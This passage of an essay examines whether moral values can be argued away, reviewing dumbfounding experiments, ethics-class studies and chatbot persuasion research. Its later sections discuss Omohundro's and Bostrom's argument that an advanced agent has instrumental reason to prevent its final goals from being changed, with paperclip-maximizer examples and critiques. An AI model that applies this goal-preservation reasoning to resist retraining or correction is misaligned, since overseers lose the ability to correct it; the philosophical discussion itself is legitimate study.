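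The interviewer played devil's advocate with students who condemned the siblings for having sex. When students mentioned birth defects, the interviewer pointed out that the siblings had used contraception, and when students thought the siblings would suffer emotionally, the interviewer replied that no harm had come to them. The share of students who thought the siblings had done nothing wrong rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons".

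According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students also heard a story about cannibalism. The experimenter invited them to drink juice that had contained a sterilised cockroach, and to sign an agreement giving him their souls after they died. For comparison, they discussed whether a man may steal to save the life of someone he loves, a question the researchers expected them to reason about calmly.

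Jonathan Haidt's explanation, which was close to Hume's, was that people feel a flash of revulsion at the incest, immediately judge it wrong, and look for reasons afterwards. On this account, the interviewer's arguments failed because the judgment had never depended on the reasons they rebutted.

But running out of reasons doesn't show that a judgment is unreasonable. Hume's man who exercised could not say why he hated pain either. If the students really had no further reason, their judgment was probably underived, and the study shows that such judgments often, but not always, survive one conversation. The rise from 20 to 32 per cent means that, on balance, about four of the roughly 25 students who first condemned the siblings had changed their minds by the end.

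### Did the students really have no reason?

The interviewer treated it as settled that nobody had come to any harm, but the students may not have believed this. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 undergraduates how believable they found several parts of the story, from 0 for not at all to 100 for completely:

| What the reader has to accept | Average rating |
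|---|---|
| The siblings will keep it a secret | 83 |
| They will never do it again | 37 |
| It will not damage their relationship | 25 |
| It will have no bad consequences for them or those close to them | 20 |

All the students rated at least one of these at 40 or below. Someone who thinks the siblings will probably regret it has an ordinary reason to object, whatever the story stipulates.

In a second study, Royzman and colleagues interviewed 28 students much as the original researchers had. Twenty-one condemned the siblings. They picked their reasons from a list of five possible harms and could add others. Nineteen of them then heard a speech that ended by calling it "a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". None of the 19 changed their minds, but the average number of listed harms chosen by the 21 students fell from two before the speech to almost none afterwards. Fifteen of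 the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

By the usual standard those 15 were dumbfounded. But when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 doubted that the siblings and the people close to them would escape bad consequences. Most of those asked to explain the inconsistency said they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there had been no harm. Some had even withdrawn the reason that the siblings *could* have been hurt. The speech did not answer that reason, because an act can be dangerous even if it causes no harm, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

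The third study looked for people who truly had no reason for condemning the siblings. Over a semester, 53 students answered surveys about the story and morality in general. To qualify, a student had to believe that the siblings' relationship and lives would not suffer, and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it hurts someone. Fourteen students qualified. Only four of them had condemned the siblings, and Royzman and colleagues interviewed all four. One woman withdrew her condemnation, and another gave up the principle that only harm makes such acts wrong. A third student said he had meant only to report what society thinks. The fourth saw the inconsistency but changed neither view. Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, which is not statistically different from zero.

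That figure is a little misleading. Most of the 53 students either approved of what the siblings did or had a reason not to, so they could not have been dumbfounded. Only three people disapproved without a reason, and one of them kept disapproving. Three people are too few to show what people usually do in that position. The two women each noticed that a principle and a judgment didn't fit and gave one of them up, as people do in pursuit of reflective equilibrium, without having learned anything new about Julie and Mark.

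The surveys also suggest that a judgment that sounds underived may in fact be derived. About two in five of the students thought that breaking a moral norm is inherently wrong, even when it hurts nobody. When the researchers asked for a further reason, 71 per cent of them mentioned bad consequences for people in general, such as what would happen if everyone ignored the norm. Their objection may have derived from concern for other people's welfare, or they may have supplied a reason because someone asked for one, as the shoppers did with the stockings.

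Beliefs about harm could also come from the judgment they seem to support. Royzman and colleagues accept that people tend to assume a wrong act must have hurt someone, so some students may have expected the siblings to suffer because they already thought the sex was wrong. If so, their judgment didn't depend on that expectation, and they would have kept it even if they had been persuaded that the siblings would not suffer.

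### Looking for dumbfounding again

Later researchers have found more dumbfounding than Royzman and colleagues did. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, noted that nobody had directly replicated the original study, and they tried several ways of measuring the effect. In two computer-based studies, participants could admit that they had no reason for their judgment, and 20 per cent of college students and 16 per cent of people recruited online did so. When the researchers also counted people who wrote only something like "it's just wrong", the rates of dumbfounding rose to 32 and 24 per cent.

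McHugh and his colleagues answered Royzman's criticism more directly in *Reasons or Rationalizations* (2020). They thought ticking a box next to a reason is poor evidence that a person's judgment depends on it. For example, a student may say that incest is wrong because it could cause harm, yet see nothing wrong with boxing. The researchers therefore excluded only participants who had also stated the reason in their own words and, in two of the studies, applied it consistently to other cases. Few people passed those tests, and some of the rest were dumbfounded.

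This is a reasonable way to look for people's real reasons, but it may be too strict, because people apply most of their principles with exceptions they have never listed. Someone who objects to incest because of the harm but accepts boxing might think that boxers know what they are risking, or might care more about harm to families than about physical injuries.

American students aren't the only people who refuse to discuss incest. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recounts that in January 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise it between consenting adults. The researchers looked for dumbfounding in China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa, and found people in each who condemned an act while admitting that they had no reason.

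Such an admission still depends partly on the circumstances. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* that people can be less likely to give reasons while doing another mental task. A person who fails to produce a reason in an experiment may think of one later.

### Reading reasons against one's choice

Dumbfounding studies use unusual stories and an interviewer who argues back. Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, instead used moral dilemmas with two options. Participants chose one, read reasons for that option, for the other, or for both, and then chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons changed their choices slightly more often than those who read only supporting ones. Most people kept their first choice whichever reasons they read, and that choice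 predicted the final one much better than their evaluation of the reasons did.

Participants also gave higher ratings to the reasons on their own side. Stanley and colleagues attributed this partly to bias, which probably explains some of it. But a person who chose to save five people because the number of lives seemed important will naturally still consider that a good reason. Dilemmas also tend to use considerations that people can see for themselves, so participants may have already weighed the opposing reasons before reading them.

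In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern when they asked less personal questions about social and political issues. Participants again rated the reasons for their own positions more highly, even after the researchers controlled for their prior knowledge. Many of those who kept their positions became more confident after reading reasons for both sides.

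A change of answer in such a study isn't always a response to reasons. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, participants judged the same dilemmas on three occasions. Those who changed an answer between the first two occasions were more likely than others to change again by the third. People who said they had thought more about a dilemma, or talked to someone about it, accounted for only a small share of the changes. So an experimenter testing whether an argument changes people's answers needs to know how many would have changed without it.

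Thinking about one's own reasons may have some effect even when nobody supplies an argument. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski report two experiments, with 165 and 249 people. People who thought about why they were choosing an option paid more attention to whether it broke a moral norm. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought of, as the news site PsyPost notes, so it isn't clear what sort of reasoning had this effect.

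### A good argument and two minutes to think

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene suspected that people often reject moral arguments because they don't take the time to consider them. In an experiment in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), 142 people from Harvard's study pool read about a brother and sister like Julie and Mark, and then an argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. Some read a weak argument, that if siblings make love there is more love in the world. Others read a stronger one, that people feel disgust at incest because inbreeding caused birth defects in our evolutionary past, so the disgust is no reason to condemn siblings who use contraception.

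The strong argument is a debunking argument, like Singer's about the footbridge, so it could in principle change an underived judgment. Paxton and colleagues found that the strong argument made readers more accepting than the weak one did, but only if they had to wait two minutes before answering. The result suggested that people can be reasoned out of a strong moral feeling if they stop and think.

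That result has not held up well. Czech researchers repeated the experiment twice and published the results in 2022 under the same title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*. In one experiment, with 347 students, neither the quality of the argument nor the time to think made a detectable difference. In the other, with 717, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was no greater for students who had two minutes to think. The researchers concluded that the extra effect of thinking time either doesn't exist or depends on the people and the setting.

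The replication atlas of FORRT, a project on open research, lists two failed replications of the 2012 paper. At least one repeated a different experiment from the paper, in which people had given more utilitarian answers to dilemmas after working through trick questions.

The Czech replications show that a single experiment of this size is weak evidence that argument works. They don't show that the argument could never persuade anyone. Two minutes is very little time to give up a lifelong conviction, and some readers may have had good replies to the argument. Many people who object to sibling incest do so because of what it does to families, and birth control doesn't prevent that.

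### Counterexamples and exceptions

It may be easier to change a principle than a judgment about a case. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel measured how strongly people agreed with a utilitarian principle about saving as many lives as possible. Most agreed strongly. The participants then considered a dilemma in which nearly everyone thinks it wrong to do what saves the most lives, such as whether a doctor should kill one patient for his organs to save five others. Afterwards they agreed with the principle less, and the change persisted several hours later.

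Horne and colleagues suggest that people can hold conflicting moral beliefs without noticing, because they have only a few of those beliefs in mind at once. The dilemma put two of them side by side. It gave people no information about the principle's real-world consequences and didn't show that the principle fails to serve some further end. So this experiment is fairly direct evidence that evaluative beliefs can change when people compare them with cases.

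It is weaker evidence that anyone lost a value. Many of the participants had probably never thought about the principle before the study. They may have lowered their ratings because they saw that the principle, as worded, covered more than they had realised, and they may have cared as much as ever about saving lives.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner studied "protected values", which people claim they would never trade off against other values. For example, someone may say that it is wrong to destroy an ancient forest however great the benefits. They asked people to try to think of benefits great enough to justify such an act. Many succeeded, and stopped calling the value absolute. Some then became less absolute about other values too. People were also more willing to make trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely.

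Under Sen's test, an exception can show that a judgment was not basic. But people who would sacrifice a forest to prevent a famine may still value the forest for its own sake. They have given up only their initial claim that it outweighs everything else. Calling a value absolute is therefore weak evidence that argument won't change what a person says about it, and it isn't much evidence of whether the value is terminal.

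### Opinions about meat, and what people ate

University courses give arguments more time than laboratory experiments do. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophy article on the topic, could watch a related video, and then joined a 50-minute discussion. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020) reports that 43 per cent of students in the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group.

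The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 included meat. Afterwards, the share fell to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52 per cent among the others.

The same researchers later taught meat ethics to 730 more students, in a study reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. All the students read and discussed an article by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched a film that included footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 per cent before the class to 54 per cent a few days afterwards, and it rose just as much among students who had not seen the film. Receipts, which covered only 113 of the students, showed meat in 51 per cent of their larger purchases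 before the class and 42 per cent afterwards. The comparison group for these purchases was not randomly assigned.

These results are good evidence that moral arguments can have an effect. They are much weaker evidence about terminal values, because Rachels's argument starts from a value that nearly all the students already had. He argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, that factory farms cause a great deal of pain, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason. A student who had never thought about how farmers raise pigs could accept this without changing any basic value. She would have thought eating bacon was acceptable because she didn't know the facts or hadn't connected them with her views on cruelty.

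A student who buys less meat may still want it as much as she did before. She may order the bean burrito while preferring the beef, because of her new opinion or because she worries about what her classmates will think. If she values the taste of beef for its own sake, that terminal value may be exactly as strong as before but outweighed more often.

Donations raise the same difficulty. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for a philosophical argument that would persuade people to give to charity. People who read the winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, offered on average about $4 of a possible $10 bonus, compared with about $2.60 for people who had read no such argument. The difference shows that the argument moved people to act, but not whether they came to care more about strangers or already cared and had found a good use for the money.

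In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) compared students taking a moral philosophy course with students taking other courses. The philosophy students changed their views on several controversies, including abortion and eating meat. Those who changed had mostly come to rely less on their intuitions. Students who deliberated more became more confident instead.

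Oktar and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses of ethics courses. The average effects were 0.29 and 0.48 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to moderate. Trusting one's intuitions less resembles what happened to the LessWrong author, who stopped treating a strong feeling about freedom as decisive. But a student may still have an intuition after discounting it as evidence, so Oktar's students may have changed what they believed about abortion without changing how they felt.

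### Attacking values directly

Milton Rokeach tried to change people's values themselves, though what he called a "terminal value" may be a derived value in the standard sense.

Rokeach asked students at Michigan State University to rank his eighteen terminal values. He then showed some of them the average ranking by earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh. He suggested that students like these cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that people who ranked equality low tended to have less sympathy for the civil rights movement, and invited them to compare the results with their own answers. In *Long-Range Experimental Modification of Values, Attitudes, and Behavior* (1971), he reported that more than a year later, these students ranked equality higher than a control group did. They were also more likely than the control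 group to respond when the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People wrote to invite participants to join.

A single session had remarkably long-lasting effects. Rokeach thought it worked by making people dissatisfied with themselves. That dissatisfaction could have come from argument, because a student who saw that she wanted freedom only for people like herself would have found a real inconsistency. It could also have come from shame at an embarrassing score, and the experiment can't separate the two.

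A ranking has another limitation, since raising equality from eleventh place to eighth pushes other values down. A student may move equality above a comfortable life only because she has decided that comfort matters less than she thought, without caring any more about equality.

In *Values as Truisms* (1998), Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed that values might be open to this sort of influence because people hold many of them as truisms. The psychologist William McGuire used this word for beliefs that nearly everyone shares and almost nobody has had to defend, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Students whom Maio and Olson asked to write down their reasons for values such as equality and helpfulness changed their ratings of how important those values were to them more than other students did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first gave students arguments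 for the values.

In these experiments, people were less steady about values that they had never learned to justify. If an underived value were like an axiom in the strong sense, having no reasons for it should have protected it. Mark Bernard, working with Maio and Olson, tested this by attacking a value. In *The Vulnerability of Values to Attack* (2003), they report that people who read an essay against equality rated equality as less important afterwards. Practice in answering arguments against equality beforehand gave them some protection.

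Bernard's experiment comes closest of these to arguing people out of a value, but it has two limitations. The researchers asked for ratings soon after the essay, so readers may have returned to their earlier views within days. Also, a person who can't say why equality matters may still value it for the sake of something else without realizing it.

### Arguing with a chatbot

*ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment* (2023), by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermeier and Matthias Uhl, describes an experiment in which 767 Americans read advice from ChatGPT about sacrificing one life to save five. ChatGPT's advice had favored the sacrifice on some occasions and opposed it on others. Readers' judgments tended to follow the advice they saw, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, but most said they would have judged the same way without it. This is a reason to be cautious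 about anyone's report of what did or didn't change their mind, including the LessWrong author's belief that reasoning had done it.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When the model was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81 per cent higher than in debates between two people. But the debates were about policies, and people's opinions on policies usually depend on what they believe the effects will be. A person who comes to favour a policy after ten minutes of debate has most likely changed one of those beliefs.

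### What a direct test would need

Nobody has yet combined the best parts of these designs. A researcher could use Royzman's questions to find people who condemn the siblings even if nobody suffers, and who still condemn them when asked to suppose that the taboo does society no good. Half of them could then read Paxton's strong argument and discuss it for an hour, as Schwitzgebel's students discussed meat. Several weeks later, the researcher would compare the two groups' judgments. To find out whether desires had changed as well as beliefs, she would have to measure something like disgust, because a person can conclude that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong and still feel disgusted by what they did.

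The main obstacle is finding enough of these people. Of Royzman's 53 students, about two in five thought that breaking a norm is inherently wrong, and fewer than a third of those gave no further reason about its consequences. That leaves six or seven students, about one in eight, and some of them may not have condemned the siblings. At that rate, recruiting 200 participants would mean screening at least 1,600 people. Researchers still could not be sure that the participants' judgments were basic, because of Sen's asymmetry.

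## Being argued out of a value and being changed in other ways

No researcher measured the LessWrong author's attachment to freedom before and after it changed. But when a reader asked how the change had happened, the author listed some reasons. The author had:

- become convinced of consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its consequences, which gave the author a principled way to handle exceptions
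- realised that rule by a "Friendly AI" would be acceptable, meaning a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than people that reliably acts for their good
- tried to run a meetup and learned how well central decision-making works
- noticed major inconsistencies in the old beliefs against authority
- noticed that those beliefs had a highly suspect origin
- noticed beauty in leading and following.

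### Argument, evidence and influence

The inconsistencies are the clearest case of argument. The author doesn't describe them, but someone who thinks all authority is wrong and happily obeys a surgeon, for example, can see without any new facts that something has to change. The thought about the friendly machine is also an argument. If authority were bad in itself, a wise and kind ruler would be objectionable too. Either the author had objected to what rulers do with their power rather than to authority itself, or thought that good government would make up for the lost freedom.

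Accepting consequentialism may have changed less than it seems. A consequentialist can value freedom for its own sake and count it among the good consequences, but she can't treat it as sacred, because she has to weigh it against everything else. This fits the author's later remark that freedom still mattered but no longer felt sacred.

The meetup provided evidence about what makes groups work. It may also have influenced the author in a way unrelated to evidence, because whoever runs a group is its authority, and most people mind authority less when it is their own. The author also had the start of a debunking argument against the old beliefs, because their origin was suspect.

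The beauty of leading and following is the hardest item to classify. People don't usually infer that something is beautiful. Millgram might say that the author learned from experience that following a leader can be worthwhile, as the accountant learned about singing, while a sceptic would say that the author had only acquired a taste. The author seems to appreciate this beauty for itself, so of all the items it looks the most like a new terminal value and the least like the result of an argument.

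Another reader objected that the opposite of freedom is being *made* to bow. This reader thought choosing to bow can be beautiful and rational, but saw no beauty in bowing against one's own values. If this reader is right, the author's new taste may always have been compatible with the old value.

The list doesn't include any mere influences, but we should expect that whether or not there were any, because hardly anyone explains a change of mind by saying that their friends had started to think differently. The shoppers who chose stockings by their position never mentioned position either. The list is good evidence of which considerations the author found relevant, but much weaker evidence that those considerations caused the change.

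### What a brainwashed person would say

When a reader asked what justified the words "reasoned out", the author admitted that the basis was rather shaky and that a brainwashed person would say the same thing. Still, it felt to the author as if only legitimate moral argument had caused the change.

The feeling of having reasoned one's way to a new view is evidence of reasoning only if people who did so are more likely to have it than people whose views changed in some other way. If both are equally likely to have it, it shouldn't change the odds, which may not have been even to begin with. Literal brainwashing is rare, but people often drift towards the opinions of those they spend time with, and this probably feels like reasoning too.

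The author found it worrying that "terminal values" could change so easily, with nothing that felt worth resisting, and wanted a sturdier basis for moral reasoning. Someone replied that circular support alone can make beliefs sturdier. For example, trust in an authority who tells you to trust them may be very hard to shake. A value's resistance to change is therefore poor evidence that it is well founded.

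The reader who had asked about "reasoned out" distinguished three views. Terminal values might never change, might change through reasoning, or might change through other processes, such as loyalty to a political tribe, which the reader called conversion. The reader thought that terminal values do appear to change, at least those of whole societies.

Reasoning and conversion can both contribute to the same change. The author might have given up a belief about authority because of the inconsistencies, and lost the disgust by getting used to being in charge. "I was reasoned out of it" would then be true only of the belief.

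### Tests for reasoned change

If the feeling of having reasoned is unreliable, we need other ways to recognise a reasoned change. Three conditions seem plausible:

- **Content.** The change responds to the considerations themselves, not to who offered them or how often.
- **Sensitivity.** The person would not have changed if the considerations had been bad.
- **Survival.** The change lasts after the person learns how it came about.

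A drug that makes someone love monarchy fails the content test because it offers no considerations. Suppose, though, that a judge thinks criminals deserve harsh sentences, whether or not the sentences do any further good. A colleague whose judgment she has trusted for thirty years tells her that he no longer thinks so, but doesn't explain why, and she becomes less confident. She has heard no argument and is responding to who spoke, but Sidgwick would say that she is right to do so. The test therefore has to allow people to respond to a speaker when they have good reason to think the speaker is likely to be right. A cult member also thinks he has good reason to trust his leader, so we would have to ask how good his reasons are.

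The sensitivity test needs a qualification, because a bad argument can also change someone's values. The test should be whether she would have kept the value if she had *found* the considerations false or irrelevant. Even then, it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a man who loves hunting reads a careful essay against it, thinks it through and gives up hunting that evening. His new girlfriend hates hunting, and he would have come to hate it too within a month, however bad the essay was. Because he would have changed anyway, the test implies that he wasn't argued out of the value, even though the essay changed him. It would be better to ask whether he would have changed *that evening* if he had found a flaw in the essay.

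The LessWrong author could apply this test to each item on the list. For example, the author could ask whether they would still have come to respect order if the meetup had flourished with nobody in charge. If so, the meetup contributed little, and either the other listed reasons were enough or something not on the list caused the change.

The survival test is sometimes too easy to pass. If you took the drug that made you adore the evil demon, you could know exactly why you adored him and go on adoring him. A reasonable change can also fail the test. Suppose a woman stops eating meat because a friend gives her good arguments, then learns that he did it to win a bet. She is so annoyed that she starts eating meat again, forgetting that the arguments are as good as they were before. The test should depend on whether learning the origin of a change gives the person a reason to reverse it, but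 to judge that, she already has to know something about which origins are bad.

None of these tests is conclusive, but they are more useful together. If a man can say which considerations persuaded him and what would have made him reject them, and still finds them convincing after learning who wanted him to hear them, he was probably reasoning. It still makes sense to ask someone who knew him at the time.

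### The argument for keeping one's terminal values

Someone who cares only about what a value aims at has reason to avoid losing it through argument as well as through a drug, even though losing it through argument may seem obviously better. *Preference stability* illustrates this with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, and he expects that he would murder people if he took the pill, so he refuses it.

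Researchers who study artificial intelligence have applied the same reasoning to machines. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them, and protecting their goals is one of these. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives an argument that applies to any agent with a final goal, his term for what it ultimately wants:

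1. The agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It is more likely to act to achieve this goal later if it still has the goal then.
3. So it has a reason now to prevent the goal from changing.

This reason is instrumental, so it doesn't require the agent to be attached to its goals in any other way. Bostrom adds that the argument doesn't apply to derived goals, which an intelligent agent will routinely want to change as it learns more.

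*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) explains why an intelligent agent is less likely than one might hope to notice that another goal is better than its own. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers making thumbtacks instead, it needs a criterion for deciding which goal is better. Its own criterion is how many paperclips would result, and switching to thumbtacks rates very badly by that standard.

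If Gandhi reasons like this, he should refuse to read a book in favour of murder if he expects it to persuade him, just as he refuses the pill.

### Exceptions

Bostrom lists four kinds of situation in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals:

- **Others can see its goals.** An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it enough to make deals.
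- **Others care what its goals are.** *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines a being intelligent enough to read a paperclip maker's code, which orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If obeying would lead to more paperclips, the machine has a reason to obey.
- **It has goals about its own goals.** A person may want to become someone whom compassion motivates.
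- **A goal costs too much to store.** If part of an agent's goal almost never affects what it does, the agent may do better to delete that part.

In each of these cases, the agent changes one goal because doing so serves the goals it already has, not because it discovers that the goal was mistaken. The same reasoning could even favour the murder pill. The LessWrong contributor erratio asks whether Gandhi should take it if he were the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. Perhaps he should if he wants as few people as possible to die, but he should still refuse if he wants above all not to be a killer himself.

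The reason for keeping a goal can also be very weak. Someone who wants a distant war to end may be able to do almost nothing about it, so whether she still cares in ten years makes almost no difference to the war. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. If any increase in the chance of peace counts as promoting her goal, she has a reason to make sure she keeps caring about the war, but one so small that she could reasonably ignore it.

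### Agents that doubt their values

People often seem happy to let their final goals drift. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know exactly what their goals are and want their beliefs about them to improve. But he thinks people sometimes willingly change the goals themselves. For example, someone who doesn't especially like children may decide to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. She may want to be the kind of person who cares about someone else in that way, or she may want the experience of being a parent and accept that her values will change.

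Doubt about what matters also gives people a reason to listen to arguments. If Gandhi thinks he might be wrong about some kinds of killing, such as killing in self-defence, he can refuse the pill and still read the book. The pill would change his mind whether or not he was wrong, whereas he may expect the book to change it only if its reasons are good. Here he is applying the sensitivity test in advance. If he learned that the book persuades all its readers through flattery, he should not read it.

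A defender of the argument for keeping goals could say that Gandhi is then protecting his real terminal value, which is to do whatever is right. This might be true of some people. But most people who hate killing care about the victims as well as about being right, so they have reason both to listen to an argument for killing and to be wary of it.

Whether an artificial agent would have such doubts depends partly on what we mean by intelligence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the thesis requires this instrumental notion of intelligence, while the claim that machines will surpass human beings requires a more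 general one. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* allows that superintelligent agents could reflect on their final goals and would sometimes do so, though it is unclear how often. Even after reflecting, an agent might find nothing wrong with a goal such as making paperclips.

### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) object to Bostrom's argument in a different way in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom's argument relies on means-rationality, but they argue that an agent who abandons a goal doesn't fail to take the means to any goal it has.

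In one of the paper's examples, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She wasn't instrumentally irrational on Monday, when there was no cake to eat, or on Tuesday, when eating cake was no longer her goal. In the online discussion of the paper, Southan stressed that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. The paper claims only that dropping the goal isn't instrumentally irrational.

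A critic in that discussion replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic argues that her decision not to press the button was irrational, because she still wanted a blue wall when she made it and pressing the button was necessary to get one. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of the means to your goal, but they make an exception when what you give up is the goal itself, because by the time you fail, you no longer have the goal. The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, whether or not you later fail at anything.

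Their disagreement partly depends on which goal we use to judge the outcome:

| | By the goal Marian has on the first day | By the goal she has at the time |
|---|---|---|
| She presses the button and finishes the wall | Success | Success |
| She doesn't press it and stops painting | Failure | No failure |

Another participant pointed out that an agent trying to do well by whatever goals it had at the time would want to give itself very easy goals. Southan replied that the argument isn't about satisfying goals and depends only on the claim that abandoning a goal doesn't frustrate anything.

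Ronya's decision seems harmless largely because most people want cake tomorrow only if they will still want it tomorrow. Many plans are like this. Someone who gives up learning the violin because she has lost interest hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and Haase thinks Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of instrumental rationality faces a difficulty because it suggests that abandoning all one's particular ends is irrational. But Gandhi doesn't want people to be murdered next year, whatever he will think about murder then. The critic is right about goals like his, and the argument of Southan and colleagues fits goals like Ronya's better.

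Another reader suggested that the argument works only if a goal need not involve a desire. Someone who tells their boss that their goal is to finish a report, but doesn't care at all whether they finish it, is not being very honest about their goal. Southan agreed that this issue needed more work, but wanted a definition of "goal" broad enough to include machines that might not care about things as people do. For people, the narrower definition, in which a goal involves a desire, is usually the relevant one. For example, a woman who values a valley for its own sake cares now about what will happen to it after she stops caring about it.

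### A man who binds his later self

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, quoted in *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989), describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who acts on the argument for keeping one's values. He will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should "think that I cease to exist".

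He does lose them, and in middle age he asks her to revoke the document. She refuses, because she made her promise to the young man and thinks only the young man could release her from it. Parfit approved of her reasoning. In his view, a person's identity over time consists in psychological connections, such as memories and continuing intentions, which can be stronger or weaker. He had argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that when these connections are weak enough, we may regard someone as a later self, distinct from the earlier self who made a promise.

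Beck raises several difficulties. If one self can't bind another by a promise, it is unclear how the young man could give away land that his later self would inherit. The wife has presumably also changed a good deal in twenty years, so her promise may no longer fully bind her. The husband has kept many of his memories, projects and character traits, and she made her promise to him, not only to him as a socialist, so he may still have some right to release her from it. Beck adds that if the young man has ceased to exist, she is his widow, whereas the document requires his wife's consent.

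The wife could avoid some of these difficulties by asking how her husband's ideals changed. Suppose he has learned that the document would leave the peasants with land they could not afford to farm, and that moneylenders would own it within a few years. The young man wanted to help the peasants, so he would have wanted her to revoke the document, and she would serve his ideals by breaking the letter of her promise. But if he has simply grown used to the idea of being rich, she should refuse, because that is the change the young man feared.

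She may find it hard to tell whether he was argued out of the value or changed in some other way. A man who has grown used to the idea of being rich will probably have found some arguments about moneylenders, and he may sincerely believe that they changed his mind. She could ask whether the arguments are any good, whether he took an interest in them before he owned the estates, and whether they would have persuaded him at twenty-five.

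Even that question has no clear answer if his terminal values have changed. Perhaps he has spent years learning to farm and has come to love the land for itself, much as Callard's music student learns to appreciate quartets that she could not have appreciated on her first day. Or perhaps he has just learned to enjoy owning land. The young man would have been sure that he just enjoyed owning it, but the young man had never farmed and could not have understood loving the land for itself.
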